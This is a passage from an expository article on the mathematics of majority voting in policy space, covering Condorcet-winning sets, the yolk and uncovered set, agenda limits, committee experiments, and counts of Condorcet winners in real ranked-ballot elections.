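| Issues | Any Euclidean electorate, best point | Even spread over a convex region, average point | Concave density, average point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
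| 3 | 75% | 57.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% | 61.6% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% | approaches 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/e, which the title of the 1988 paper rounds up to 64%. The 1991 theorem covers a wider class of densities, including those whose logarithm is concave, such as the normal distribution. In this class, a rival can win 63.2% of the votes against the average position even on a single issue. For example, if the density falls exponentially from its peak at 0 and the average is 1, 63.2% of the voters are below the average.

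The density condition rules out a thinly populated middle between two well-populated places. Polarised electorates fail it, as do electorates clustered around several party programmes or arranged in a ring. Without the condition, the average position can lose heavily. If 90% of voters are at one point and 10% at another, the average lies between them and loses nine to one to the larger camp's point, which is a Condorcet winner. The theorem also assumes an electorate large enough to describe with a smooth density, so its guarantee does not cover a committee of seven.

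### One option on a fixed ballot

If the group must choose from a list, the best-placed point may not be on it. De Azevedo and Hennebelle calculated what share of the vote the best available option can lose to a rival in the worst electorate, with any number of voters and options in the plane. The values were already known for the case where both sides can choose any point.

| Options the group can choose | Possible rivals | Euclidean | City-block or maximum |
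|---|---|---|---|
| Any point | Any point | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A fixed ballot | The same ballot | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| The voters' ideal points | The voters' ideal points | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| The voters' ideal points | Any point | 1 | 3/4 |

The entry of 1/2 reflects the stable coordinate-wise median. The entry of 1 is a limit. If 100 Euclidean voters have ideal points at the corners of a convex polygon, a line can separate any corner from the other 99, and that corner loses by 99 votes to one to its mirror image across the line.

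Under Euclidean distance, the two-thirds guarantee still holds when the ballot is fixed. Let x be a centrepoint, which need not be on the ballot, and let s be the listed option closest to x. For any other listed option c, x is at least as close to s as to c, so x is not on c's side of the bisector between s and c. The voters who prefer c all lie on that side, which is a half-plane that does not contain x, so they make up at most two thirds of the electorate. The bound cannot be lowered, because (1,1), (1.5,1.5) and (2,0.4) form a cycle in which each option loses to another by two to one when A, B and C vote.

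Replacing x with the nearest listed option fails for city-block and maximum distance, since the supporters of an option need not fill a convex region. The counting argument for Greenberg's fixed ballot still gives a limit, because under either distance at most four options can be somebody's last choice. Suppose each option lost to another with more than three quarters of the voters against it. Some of these defeats would then form a cycle. Every voter ranks some option in the cycle last, and so opposed the step in which that option won. At most four steps were won by somebody's last choice, and fewer than a quarter of the voters opposed each one, so these voters cannot add up to the whole electorate. Therefore, at least one option never loses with more than three quarters of the voters against it.

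De Azevedo and Hennebelle also give an example with maximum distance in which every option loses to another by a wide margin. The options are (2,1), (−1,2), (−2,−1) and (1,−2), and the voters are at (3,4), (−4,3), (−3,−4) and (4,−3). The first voter is at distances of 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the four options, respectively. Each subsequent voter's ranking starts one option later in the cycle, so each option loses to the one before it by three votes to one. If (0,0) were also on the ballot, it would beat each of the four by two votes to one, with one voter indifferent.

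So city-block voters have the better guarantee when they can choose any point, but Euclidean voters have it when the choice is limited to a fixed ballot.

### Choosing a small group of options

Voters can choose several options together instead of requiring a larger majority. A *Condorcet-winning set* is a set of options such that no more than half of the voters prefer any one outside option to every option in the set. A Condorcet winner is a winning set of size one. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea for electing committees, where a voter is satisfied if they prefer at least one member to the outside candidate.

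If the ballot consists of (1,1), (1.5,1.5) and (2,0.4), each option loses to another by two votes to one. Any two of them still form a winning set, because only one voter prefers the third to both.

Under city-block distance, there is always a winning set of at most four options, whatever options are on the ballot. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, 2024) proves this by drawing a vertical and a horizontal line through the coordinate-wise median, which divides the plane into four quadrants. The options closest to the median, one from each quadrant that contains any, form a winning set.

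To see why, put the median at (0,0), and let s be the chosen option and c an unchosen option in the upper right quadrant. Suppose c is higher than s by a on the first issue and by b on the second, where a or b may be negative. Since s is at least as close to the median as c, a + b is not negative. Suppose also that a is at least as large as b, exchanging the issues if necessary. Then a is at least as large as the absolute value of b.

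At least half of the voters are at or to the left of the median. For each of them, c is farther away than s by a on the first issue and closer by at most |b| on the second, so none of them prefers c to s. At most half of all voters therefore prefer c. The same argument covers the other quadrants. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees extends the result to maximum distance.

The proof shows more than a winning set requires, because each outsider fails to beat one particular member, not just the group as a whole. This suggests that fewer than four options might be enough. Lassota and colleagues claimed in the journal version of their paper, in *Operations Research Letters*, that one of the four can always be left out, but they returned to four in a corrected preprint after Louis-Roy Langevin found an error in that step. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha,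 Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) still reports that the smallest number that is always enough in the plane is two or three. Lassota and colleagues have proved only that it is between two and four for city-block and maximum distance.

Under Euclidean distance, de Azevedo and Hennebelle also showed that four options always suffice. Mark de Berg and Geert van Wordragen had shown that, for any electorate, one can place four points so that every convex region with more than half of the ideal points contains at least one of them. Replacing each point with the closest option on the ballot gives a winning set, by the argument that gave two thirds for a single option. Three points can be placed so that every convex region with more than 8/15 of the ideal points contains at least one of them, so one can always choose three options against which no rival wins more than 53.3% of the vote. Three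 options would suffice if 8/15 could be lowered to one half, which the best known lower bound, 5/11, does not rule out.

### When the voters are the candidates

In many small elections, such as a department choosing a committee from its own members, the candidates are the voters. De Azevedo and Hennebelle proved that in this case three members are enough to form a winning set under city-block or maximum distance, even if the rival can be any point in the plane.

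Under city-block distance, the voters who prefer a rival to a given member all lie strictly on one side of a vertical or horizontal line through that member's position. The smallest upright rectangle around the voters who prefer the rival to all three members therefore contains none of the three. To prevent any rival from winning a majority against all three, it is enough to choose three ideal points such that every upright rectangle with more than half of the voters contains at least one of them.

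De Azevedo and Hennebelle find the three points by dividing the plane into four columns and four rows, each with a quarter of the voters. Any rectangle with more than half of the voters must contain the crossing of the two middle lines, since otherwise it would fit into two rows or two columns. They work through six cases, according to which of the four cells around the crossing are empty, and choose three ideal points in each. The best earlier result for three points covered only rectangles with more than 9/16 of the voters. Two points are not always enough for this method, because in some electorates any two points miss a rectangle with 4/7 of the voters.

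Two options do suffice, for any of these distances, if all the options are equally far from some point (under Euclidean distance, if they lie on a circle). Start with any option as the first member and go around the circle, counting the voters who have each option as their favourite, until the total passes half of the voters. The option reached is the second member. (If one option is the favourite of at least half of the voters, take that one instead.) The options a voter likes at least as much as a given rival form one unbroken arc. A voter who prefers the rival to both members therefore has a favourite on the same side of them as the rival, and each side contains the favourites of fewer than half of the voters.

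### Any election at all

Without any restriction on preferences, it was unclear for years whether a fixed number of options would always be enough. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved only a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. With an odd number of voters, some option beats at least half of the others, so repeatedly choosing such an option and removing it along with everything it beats leaves nothing after a logarithmic number of rounds. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues then proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that six options are always enough, and Haoyu Song, Thanh Nguyen and Young-San Lin later reduced this to five.

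Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, adapt a short proof of this result. Suppose that no group of up to five options is a winning set. We can then choose, for each group, a rival that more than half of the voters prefer to all its members. A fixed-point theorem gives a lottery over the options such that the rival to a group of five draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

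For any one voter, we can line up the options from worst to best along a line of length 1, giving each a length equal to its probability in the lottery, and mark the option that covers position 0.67. If the voter prefers the rival to all five drawn options, then either the rival is above the marked option or all five are below it. The first event has a probability of at most 0.33, and the second at most 0.67⁵, or about 0.135. On average over the draws, at most 46.5% of the voters therefore prefer the rival to all five. This contradicts the assumption that more than half always do, so some group of at most five must be a winning set.

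With four options, the best mark is at 0.63 and the limit is 52.8%, just too high to rule out a majority for a rival. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives the limit for any number of options k as 1 − (k − 1)/k^(k/(k−1)), which is 75% for two options and 61.5% for three. For about sixty or more options, a different limit of about 4.91/k of the votes is better. With a hundred options, it is 4.9%, compared with 5.5% from the first formula.

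Elkind, Lang and Saffidine constructed elections in which no two options form a winning set, and Christian Geist found one with only six voters and six options. Nobody has found an election that needs four, and Charikar and colleagues conjecture that three always suffice. Epoch AI's collection of open problems lists the search for a counterexample as unsolved, in the entry *Condorcet Winning Sets*. *MILP the Gap* (2026) turns the question into an optimisation problem, in which a computer searches for the electorate where even the best group of a given size loses the largest share of voters to a rival. De Azevedo and Hennebelle read the computed results as a sign that four options are enough.

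Colinot and Newman restated the question in terms of networks of arrows. They consider networks in which a loop-free set of nodes can be drawn at random so that every node has a more than even chance of being in it. The loop-free sets take the place of voters. They showed that k options suffice in every election exactly if every such network has a set of at most k nodes such that no single node points to all of them. They had hoped to disprove the conjecture with networks that have an arrow between every two nodes, but ChatGPT found a proof that two nodes always suffice there. Any counterexample must therefore include two nodes with no arrow between them. The general answer is still known only to be three, four or five.

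## How far outcomes can drift, and what Condorcet-consistent rules choose when nothing wins

McKelvey's chains of votes can take a group of Euclidean voters anywhere in the plane, but no single vote can take it very far outward from the centre of the *yolk*, which is a kind of middle for the group. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and the limit depends on its radius r.

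For three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideal points. Every median line either extends a side of the triangle or passes through a corner into the triangle, and both kinds meet this circle. A smaller circle would miss at least one side, because no point is closer to all three sides than the centre of the inscribed circle, as the proof of McKelvey's theorem showed. For A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), the centre is about (1.65, 1.65) and the radius about 1.20.

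### At most two radii per vote

**Theorem.** If y beats x, then y is less than 2r farther from the centre of the yolk than x is.

To prove this, measure positions along the line from x to y, with x at 0 and y at L. More than half of the voters are beyond the midpoint L/2, so any median line at a right angle to this direction is also beyond L/2. The yolk touches that median line, so the position p of its centre is greater than L/2 − r. By Pythagoras's theorem,

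(distance from centre to y)² − (distance from centre to x)² = (L − p)² − p² = L(L − 2p) < 2rL.

The left side equals the difference between the two distances times their sum. The sum is at least L, so the difference is less than 2r.

The three-vote agenda that took A, B and C from (1,1) to (−5.2, 1.1) moved the outcome 2.26, 1.57 and 2.13 farther from the centre in successive votes. Each vote could have moved it at most 2.40 farther, so the agenda was close to the fastest possible.

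An agenda of k votes can therefore add at most 2kr to the distance from the centre. The whole journey added 5.95, which takes at least three votes when the yolk radius r is 1.20 and would take at least 30 if r were 0.1. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that an agenda approaching the limit must also alternate between opposite sides of the yolk, because the most distant options that can beat the current one lie on the opposite side.

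A rule against large changes therefore greatly slows outward movement. Suppose r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the current policy. From a policy 2 away from the centre, one vote can still add the full 2 units to that distance, but from 10 away it can add at most 0.58, and from 30 away at most 0.20.

Moving inward is much easier. With an odd number of voters, the same proof shows that any option more than 2r closer to the centre than the current policy beats it. If an agenda setter has led the group far out, anyone else allowed to make a proposal can bring it back to the centre in one vote.

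### Covering and the uncovered set

Miller introduced the uncovered set in 1980 for finite lists of options. An option x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option covers. Ties aside, for every rival, an uncovered option beats either that rival or something that beats it.

A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so it is the only uncovered one. Without a Condorcet winner, some options are still uncovered, because covering cannot form a cycle. Every point outside the triangle ABC is covered, because it loses unanimously to some point in the triangle.

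McKelvey gave a bound for the plane in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Choice*, a 1983 working paper published as an article in 1986.

**Theorem (McKelvey).** The uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre of the yolk.

The proof uses the two-radius rule twice. Let y be more than 4r from the centre c. Any option that c fails to beat is at most 2r from c, so it is more than 2r closer to c than y is and therefore beats y. This means c beats everything that y beats. Since c also beats y, c covers y.

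Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, lowered the bound to 3.7r by computer calculation, using a point slightly off the centre to do the covering. Miller (2006), in *In Search of the Uncovered Set*, used a program to draw the uncovered sets of many groups and found that the boundary generally lies only 2r to 2.5r from the centre, or about 3r when most ideal points are on the outer edge of the group.

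The uncovered set is known exactly for three voters. Feld and colleagues show that a corner of the triangle is uncovered if and only if its angle is at least 60 degrees. The angle at A is 61.9 degrees and the angles at B and C are 59.0 degrees, so A's ideal point is uncovered and the other two are not. The covered regions near B and C each end at an arc of an ellipse whose foci are the other two voters' ideal points, and neither reaches 0.002 into the triangle. Unanimity already excludes everything outside the triangle, so the uncovered set rules out little more.

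The coordinate-wise median (1,1) is also uncovered, and so is (2.5, 2.5), the result of voting on the total and the difference of two budgets. Each is a point where two median lines, M and N, cross at a right angle. For any option z off M, the closest point on M beats z. The crossing point beats every other point on M, because N is a median line. So the crossing point beats z either directly or through one intermediate option. A committee that votes on one issue at a time therefore gets an uncovered result for any two issues at right angles.

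### Strategic voters and competing candidates

McKelvey studied the uncovered set because three quite different processes produce outcomes inside it: competition between two candidates, bargaining in small committees, and strategic voting in legislatures.

The simplest case is two candidates who each want only to win. If position x covers position y, then x defeats y and every position that y defeats, so neither candidate has a reason to choose y. If both candidates see this, they choose uncovered positions, which lie within 4r of the centre.

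Suppose a committee votes on a list of motions in a fixed order, with the winner of each vote facing the next motion. All members know the list and each other's preferences, and they vote for whichever motion leads to the better final result. If a motion y on the list fails, it loses either to the final outcome or to another option that would have replaced it later, and the final outcome beats that option too. No motion on the list can therefore cover the outcome, and if the centre of the yolk is on the list, the outcome is within 4r of it. Feld, Grofman and Miller state this result in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, with the condition that the centre is on the list.

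In a group as small as A, B and C, the agenda setter still has a great deal of power when members vote strategically. B's plan to move the group from (1,1) to (4,1) by way of (3.9,3.9) fails if C looks ahead. But B can change the order, using a construction that Feld and colleagues describe. The committee first votes between (1,1) and (4,1), and the winner then faces (3.9,3.9). In that second vote, (1,1) would lose because B and C would vote against it, but (4,1) would win with the support of A and B. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is (3.9,3.9) or (4,1), so A votes for (4,1), although A much prefers (1,1) to either.

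Many parliaments vote on the status quo last, which constrains B more. The outcome must then beat (1,1) in a direct vote, and the best outcome B can get is about (3.1,1.9), 1.3 from B's ideal point.

### How large the yolk is

All these limits are tight only when the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters. *The almost surely shrinking yolk* (Tovey 2010) shows that the yolk shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows, whether that number is odd or even, if their ideal points are drawn independently from a *centred* distribution. A distribution is centred at a point if, for every line that misses the point, less than half of the population lies on the side of the line away from the point. The normal distribution and the uniform distribution over a rectangle are both centred.

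Tovey's theorem does not establish how quickly this happens. In simulations Miller describes, the average radius falls once there are more than about a dozen voters. With several hundred, it is about a quarter of its size in small groups. In larger groups it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate roughly halves the radius. In an unclustered legislature of 435 members, the win set of a point well away from the centre is almost the perfect circle it would be with a total median.

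Clustered ideal points can prevent this. Miller also drew 435 ideal points in two separate clusters of 218 and 217, a pattern close to that of the modern U.S. House of Representatives. Almost all the median lines cross in a small area between the clusters, but at least one runs along the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk must also touch that line, so it is much larger than in the unclustered case and lies against the majority's side. If one member moved from the larger cluster to the smaller, the yolk would jump to the other side.

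If the population is split equally among three clusters at A, B and C, the radius stays at 1.20 however large the electorate grows. In a large random sample, each cluster almost certainly has less than half of the voters and any two together have more than half, so the median lines are the same as for three voters.

### What the rules choose

Without a Condorcet winner, Condorcet-consistent rules can make different choices. Three of the best-known kinds extend to the plane as follows:

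- *Minimax*, also called the Simpson-Kramer rule, chooses the points with the lowest worst share, so it minimises the largest vote that any rival can win.
- *Copeland's rule* chooses, from a finite list, the option that beats the most others. In the plane it chooses the point whose win set has the smallest area, which political scientists call the strong point.
- Rules that choose from the uncovered set differ in which of its points they pick, but they never pick a covered one.

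The table compares them for three groups. The second group is B, C and a voter at (3,1.9), who is almost on the line between B and C. The third is five voters at (0,0), (2,0.5), (−1,0), (0,3) and (0,−1), who would have a total median at the origin if the voter at (2,0.5) were at (2,0) instead.

| | A, B and C | B, C and (3,1.9) | Five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the yolk | (1.65, 1.65) | (3.025, 1.925) | (−0.01, 0.08) |
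| Radius of the yolk | 1.20 | 0.035 | 0.08 |
| Uncovered set | The triangle, except tiny tips at B and C | A patch within about 0.1 of (3,1.9) | A patch within about 0.2 of the origin |
| Copeland | (1.64, 1.64) | (3.001, 1.901) | (−0.002, 0.013) |
| Minimax | The whole triangle | The whole triangle | The segment from (0,0) to (0, 0.17) |

The Copeland point, which has the smallest win set, is easy to calculate. In each direction, a point's win set extends twice as far as the median line perpendicular to that direction, so its area depends on the sum, over all directions, of the squared distances from the point to the median lines. The Copeland point minimizes this sum, and the win set of a point at distance t from it is larger by exactly πt². For A, B and C, the smallest win set has an area of 3.14, while that of (1,1) has an area of 5.71.

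Guillermo Owen and Lloyd Shapley showed that the Copeland point is a weighted average of the ideal points. Each voter's weight is the share of directions in which that voter is the median. With three voters, this is the angle at the voter's corner of the triangle of ideal points, divided by 180 degrees. A's weight is therefore 0.344, and B and C each have a weight of 0.328.

A covered point has a larger win set than the point that covers it, so the Copeland point is always uncovered. An agenda setter also needs at most two votes to move the group from any option to any other closer to the Copeland point, because the current option cannot cover the closer one.

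In the five-voter group, the voters at (0,3) and (0,−1) have no effect on which option wins a majority vote. If they vote for different options, they cancel out. If they vote for the same option, so does the voter at the origin, who is between them, and the three are a majority. At least one of the other two voters also votes for it, because the segment between those two crosses the segment from (0,0) to (0,3), so the same option would win among the remaining three. Miller calls such voters invisible. They do affect minimax, which depends on the size of a majority as well as on which option wins. With only the other three voters, minimax would have chosen their whole triangle.

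As a group approaches one with a total median, the yolk shrinks to that point. The uncovered set and the Copeland point converge on it too, since both lie within 3.7r of the yolk's centre. Minimax is less reliable. In the five-voter group, moving the voter at (2,0.5) to (2,0.01) shrinks the minimax segment to a length of 0.003. But in the flat triangle, minimax ties the ideal points of B and C with (3,1.9), because each of the three loses to some rival by two to one. Once the third voter reaches (3,2), minimax chooses that point alone. With three voters, two to one is the only possible margin short of unanimity, so minimax scores cannot separate near-stability from the worst case.

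Gerald Kramer gave minimax a political rationale in 1977. He showed that if two parties take turns proposing the platform that wins the most votes against the other's last one, their platforms approach the minimax set. The centre of the yolk long had no such interpretation, but *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) supplies one. Suppose a planner knows each voter's ideal point only to within a distance δ, and changes policy only if a majority would prefer the change wherever the ideal points lie within that distance. The smallest δ at which some policy is safe from change is the radius of the yolk, and that policy is the yolk's centre.

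### Small frictions that restore stability

The yolk also shows how much friction a group needs to stop cycling. The simplest friction is a rule that a new proposal must be at least some distance m from the current policy. A point's win set extends twice as far as the distance from that point to its farthest median line. That distance is smallest at the centre of the yolk, where it equals the yolk's radius r. So if m is at least 2r, no permitted proposal beats the centre, but if m is smaller, every point loses to some permitted proposal.

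For larger m, a zone of points becomes stable. Feld and Grofman prove that every point less than m/2 − r from the centre is stable and that no point more than m/2 + r away is. The inner limit is exact for (1,1), which is 0.92 from the centre and becomes stable when m reaches 4.24, its distance from (4,4).

This rule is drastic for A, B and C. Even the minimum, 2.40, is more than half the distance between A's ideal point and B's. A group that protects (1,1) could not move directly from one member's ideal point to another's. For the five voters in the table, a minimum difference of 0.16 is enough, although their ideal points are up to 4 apart.

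Voters may also refuse to support a change unless it brings them closer to their ideal point by at least some amount e. Tovey (1991), in *The Instability of Instability*, proves that the centre of the yolk is then stable whenever e is greater than r. If a voter gains at least e from a move of length L away from the centre, their ideal point lies at least (L + e)/2 from the centre, measured along the direction of the move. Since L cannot be less than e, this distance is at least e and therefore more than r. If such voters were a majority, some median line would miss the yolk, which is impossible because the yolk by definition meets every median line. A threshold above r is sufficient but not always necessary, and for A, B and C about 0.33 is enough.

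If e is greater than 2r, every successful proposal brings the outcome closer to the centre, so there are no cycles either. Martin and colleagues cite a result by Tovey that puts an upper limit on the number of votes such a group needs to reach a stable policy.

Tovey proves the most general result. If ideal points are drawn at random from a centred distribution, then for any fixed m or e above zero, however small, there is a stable point with probability 1 as the number of voters grows. Without friction, such electorates almost never have one. The centre of the distribution becomes stable because the supporters of any permitted rival all lie beyond some line a fixed distance from the centre. These supporters make up less than half of the population, by a margin that does not depend on the rival, and the shares in a large enough sample are close to those in the population.

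Tovey shows that other frictions have the same effect if policies come in fixed steps, such as whole-percentage tax rates, or if a fixed share of voters supports the status quo regardless of the alternative. He gives several reasons why voters might resist small changes, including the cost of adjusting to a new policy and uncertainty about its consequences.

Tovey doubts that real electorates are perfectly centred, and extends the result to those that are not. The friction e must then exceed the radius of the population's yolk, or the friction m must exceed twice that radius. An electorate divided evenly among three camps at A, B and C therefore needs as much friction with a million voters as with three.

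## Evidence from committees, elections and surveys

Nobody can observe a voter's ideal point directly. In the laboratory, experimenters set both the ideal points and the distance measure by paying participants according to where the group's decision falls. Ballots from real elections show whether there was a Condorcet winner among the candidates, but not why. Surveys give some indication of which distance measure voters use.

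### Committees with paid ideal points

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, ran the experiment that became the model for most later ones. A committee of five chose a point in a plane, and each member's pay depended on its location. Members could propose points, and a new proposal replaced the current one if a majority preferred it. The meeting ended when a majority voted to stop. Members could learn how the others ranked the proposals but could not discuss amounts of money, which made side deals difficult.

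In the committees whose ideal points allowed an unbeaten point, decisions clustered tightly around it, and it predicted them better than any rival theory. Fiorina and Plott compared 16 theories, although Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, count only 14 distinct ones, which make eight different predictions between them. The clustering supports the idea that groups find an unbeaten point when they have one. The experiments don't show how often real committees have one, because the experimenters chose the ideal points.

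Another 15 committees had no unbeaten point, but their decisions still fell close together. Fiorina and Plott remarked that the pattern "does not explode". The coordinate-wise median and the minimax set, which also appear in the theory, predicted these decisions poorly. Minimax depends on the size of majorities, but a member of a five-person committee who already has three votes gains nothing from a fourth.

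Committees with high monetary stakes produced considerably different results from those with low stakes, which Fiorina and Plott took as a warning about experiments that give people little reason to care.

The rule for ending a meeting also affects which outcomes count as stable. Michael Taylor, who with Douglas Rae had argued that city-block voters always have a stable point, ran committee experiments with Peter Halfpenny in 1973. Their experiments ended once a motion had defeated five alternatives, and they treated that motion as the equilibrium. Fiorina and Plott checked how this rule would have affected 40 of their own committees. It would have changed the outcome in 17 of them, because some proposal defeated five or more others but did not become the decision. Five victories are weak evidence that a point is unbeaten, since the options that beat it may fill only a few narrow petals,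 and the first five rivals may all lie outside them.

A single meeting may also be too short a test. In Sauermann's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), each committee had one of two preference arrangements from Fiorina and Plott and made many decisions in a row with the same preferences. Over time, decisions moved away from the unbeaten point, and committees without such a point did not behave noticeably differently. If this result holds up, the first finding of 1978 is less secure than the second. Paid committees do settle in a small area, but an unbeaten point may not be the reason.

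### The uncovered set and its rivals

The best-known explanation for the clustering is the uncovered set, the options that beat every rival directly or through one intermediate vote. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, report that 12 of the 15 decisions made when no point was unbeaten fell inside this set. Grofman and Godfrey report that a 2006 reanalysis of nearly a dozen older experiments found 90% of all decisions there.

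These experiments predate any method for drawing the uncovered set of five voters. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues 2008) reports new experiments designed to test the uncovered set. Each member's pay fell with the straight-line distance between the outcome and their ideal point. Voting started from a point outside the polygon formed by the ideal points, so everyone stood to gain from some change. A randomly chosen member made a proposal, and the group voted on it and then on whether to continue. Committees of five used computers and could exchange anonymous messages freely, while groups of 35 used paper and had little or no communication.

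| Group | Sessions | Decisions inside the uncovered set | Inside, or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because that uncovered set covered about 64% of the polygon. The second row is a better test, because changing one member's ideal point moved the uncovered set and shrank it to 18% of the polygon. Random points from the polygon would have landed inside it in about 5 of 28 sessions, while the committees' outcomes did so in 17.

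The uncovered set predicted decisions less well in the groups of 35, where fewer than half fell inside it. Across all 103 sessions, 65 decisions fell inside, or 78 counting near misses. Bianco and colleagues describe the outcomes as overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, but that description depends a good deal on how "near" is defined.

Other theories predict much the same area. Grofman and Godfrey note that the strong point, the point with the smallest win set, also accounts for 90% of the older outcomes. Bianco and colleagues describe an attempt to test the strong point against the uncovered set by dividing the plane into four quadrants around the strong point and counting the decisions in each. The counts were unequal and followed each quadrant's share of the uncovered set, which the researchers took as evidence against the strong point. But that conclusion assumes that groups drawn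 to the strong point would miss it equally often in every quadrant.

A third explanation is fairness. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann (2021) held the uncovered set fixed and varied how evenly the available points divided the money among members. The results strongly supported the view that members care about each other's pay.

The running example shows why such an experiment is necessary. For A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), the point equally far from all three ideal points is (1.7, 1.7). The centre of the yolk, the strong point, the average of the ideal points and the point with the smallest total distance to them are all within 0.1 of it. A committee's choice of (1.65, 1.65) would be consistent with all of these theories.

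None of this tests the chaos theorems directly, because they concern what a person who controls the proposals could do, and nobody controlled the proposals in these experiments. The experiments that paid subjects by straight-line distance also don't show whether city-block voters would settle at the coordinate-wise median.

### Legislatures

Bianco and colleagues also summarise studies of real legislatures. In 1974 the United States Senate amended an education bill that raised two issues: how much the federal government should do and how far it should push racial integration. Senators' positions on the two were only weakly correlated. The Democratic leadership's bill started well outside the uncovered set, and a series of successful amendments moved it inside.

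The final bill was also in the region that no 60-vote majority would have changed, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. The two regions overlap so much that the final bill's position cannot show which one governed the outcome. Bianco and colleagues instead point to the amendments, which need only a simple majority. They argue that few should have succeeded if the 60-vote region had governed the outcome. The positions of senators and bills are estimates, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a laboratory decision.

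The Israeli parliament is the clearest real case of an unbeaten point in two dimensions. After the 1992 election, the Labor Party's position on security and religion, the two most important issues, beat every other. Bianco and colleagues write that this was not uncommon at the time. The theorems showing that such points are rare assume that ideal points do not cluster, but a disciplined party puts dozens of votes at the same point.

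In 1996 Israel began electing its prime minister separately. Voters' positions hardly changed, but more small parties won seats and the parliament's uncovered set grew. After parliament restored the old system, a new party, Kadima, occupied the unbeaten point.

### Condorcet winners in real ballots

Ranked ballots allow a direct count of Condorcet winners. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, assembled the largest recent collection.

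| Source | Elections | Average number of options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly 2004–2024 | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 (in polls with a winner) | 5,884 (26.4%) |

*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) also finds that few elections lack a Condorcet winner. Of the 1,171 real elections it covers, most of them for several seats, 13 had none.

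These rates are far below those expected if voters ranked the candidates at random. With a large number of such voters, about 25% of elections with five candidates and 37% of those with seven would have no Condorcet winner.

Both American cycles were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

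*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) raises the possibility that the Minneapolis cycle would have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five candidates. It calls the Oakland cycle the first documented one in an election where voters could rank every candidate.

The internet polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots, and in small groups two options often tie. A tie at the top rules out a Condorcet winner even without a cycle, so the 26.4% is not the share of polls with cycles.

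Most of the American races used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. It nearly always elects the Condorcet winner, according to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023). Alaska's special congressional election in August 2022 was an exception. Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-place votes.

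The counts make majority rule look more stable than it is. They include elections in which one candidate has more than half of the first-place votes, which makes a cycle at the top impossible, and they leave out voters who express no preference between two candidates.

### Why a short ballot usually has a winner

According to the theorems, an unbeaten point is rare when any point can be proposed. Voters in an election choose among only a few points, and majority cycles among so few are rare in a large electorate.

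The yolk gives a rough idea of how rarely three candidates form a cycle. A majority vote can move the outcome at most two yolk radii farther from the yolk's centre, so three candidates can form a cycle only if their distances from that centre are all within four yolk radii of each other. For 101 voters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the yolk has a radius of 0.016. Three candidates placed at random inside the circle meet the condition about 2% of the time, and even then they may not cycle. Yet when any point can be proposed, these voters have no unbeaten point, and points near the centre beat each other in cycles.

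Adding candidates makes it more likely that several stand close to the centre, and removing voters usually makes the yolk larger. For both reasons, a poll with nine options and 33 voters is more prone to majority cycles than a council election with seven candidates and 5,000 voters.

In the 1980s, Feld and Grofman offered another reason that does not depend on geometry. They argued that partial single-peakedness is enough, because the majority can behave as if everyone placed the candidates on one line even when many voters do not, as long as their departures from that line largely cancel out.

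Suppose 100 voters rank a left, a middle and a right candidate, L, M and R:

| Ranking | Voters | Reverse ranking | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, R | 28 | R, M, L | 26 |
| M, L, R | 14 | R, L, M | 10 |
| M, R, L | 12 | L, R, M | 10 |

Twenty voters put M last, so the group's preferences are not single-peaked along this line. Two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise vote. Removing all such pairs leaves 2 voters who rank the options L, M, R, 4 who rank them M, L, R and 2 who rank them M, R, L, and all of these rankings are single-peaked. In the full group, M beats L by 52 to 48 and R by 54 to 46.

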